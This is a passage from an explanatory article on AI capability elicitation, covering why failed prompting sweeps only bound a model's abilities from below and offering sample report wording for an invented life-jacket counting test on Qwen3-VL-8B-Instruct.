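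Developers have been similarly cautious in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its December 2024 card for o1, OpenAI described the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities as a lower bound, since further prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding could bring out more.

Fine-tuning doesn't remove the uncertainty entirely. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives some mundane reasons why it might fail to bring out a capability. If a model does a task best with a strategy humans don't use, training it to imitate human solutions would hold it back. The training might also need more examples than the evaluator has. The claim that a model lacks a capability therefore still depends on a judgement about how thorough the attempts were.

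### How long a failure stays informative

A new elicitation method can overturn a null result even if the model hasn't changed. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes elicited latent capabilities long after a model's release. A sweep can cover only the methods its designer knows, so one run on GPT-3 in 2021 would probably have left out chain-of-thought.

Models also change over time. Three of the four models in the Relay Chain sweep date from 2024, and none is large. The result isn't direct evidence about a successor, even one with nearly the same name. Larger and newer models may respond differently to prompts, as the larger Qwen3-VL models did to worked examples and the six frontier models Zhang tested did to chain-of-thought. But Zhang compared only direct and step-by-step answers, which doesn't show how those models would do in a full sweep for a latent capability.

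The reasoning budget can change the result of a sweep even when the model's weights are fixed. A tester who allowed Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct only direct answers on the card task would have reported about 6%, but the model reached 48% with reasoning. A null result under a 512-token limit therefore applies only to that limit. Testers should rerun the sweep when a new prompting method becomes popular or longer responses become practical, and keep the images private until then.

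### Wording for the report

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a single protocol for pre-registering and reporting AI evaluations. Joining the two makes sense, because a registered plan already contains most of what a careful conclusion needs. The examples below use the invented life-jacket test, with a model that gives a mixture of right and wrong answers to the plain question. A failed sweep might read:

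In October 2026, we tested whether prompting helps Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct judge if a boat carries enough life jackets. We chose the best of twelve registered prompts using 100 pairs of photographs, then ran it on 250 new pairs. Accuracy rose from 60% to 62% on boats with enough jackets and from 44% to 46% on boats with one too few. These gains did not meet our criterion, even when we counted unreadable answers as correct. In each condition, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the gain is 7.7 points. The model counted people and jackets correctly on 84% of pilot images. Written reasoning helped it on our control task, but we had no such control for worked examples or high-stakes framing. We did not try fine-tuning, outside tools or responses above 4,096 tokens, and we make no claim about other prompts or models.

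The bound applies only to the prompt the tester ran on the 250 new pairs. The other eleven prompts scored lower on the first 100 pairs, which is weaker evidence against them.

A report of a success can say less about what the tester didn't try, because one working prompt is enough. It has to say more about what the prompt gave away:

We asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to write down the number of people and the number of life jackets before answering. On 250 new pairs of photographs, this raised its accuracy from 60% to 79% on boats with enough jackets and from 44% to 72% on boats with one too few. We chose this prompt from twelve, using separate photographs. Neutral text of the same length changed accuracy by at most 3 points, and the prompt brought no gain on blank images. The prompt specifies what to count but doesn't give the counts or the answer. This model can therefore make the comparison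 from a photograph when prompted to count first. Users who ask the plain question should expect lower accuracy. We have not tested other objects or other models.
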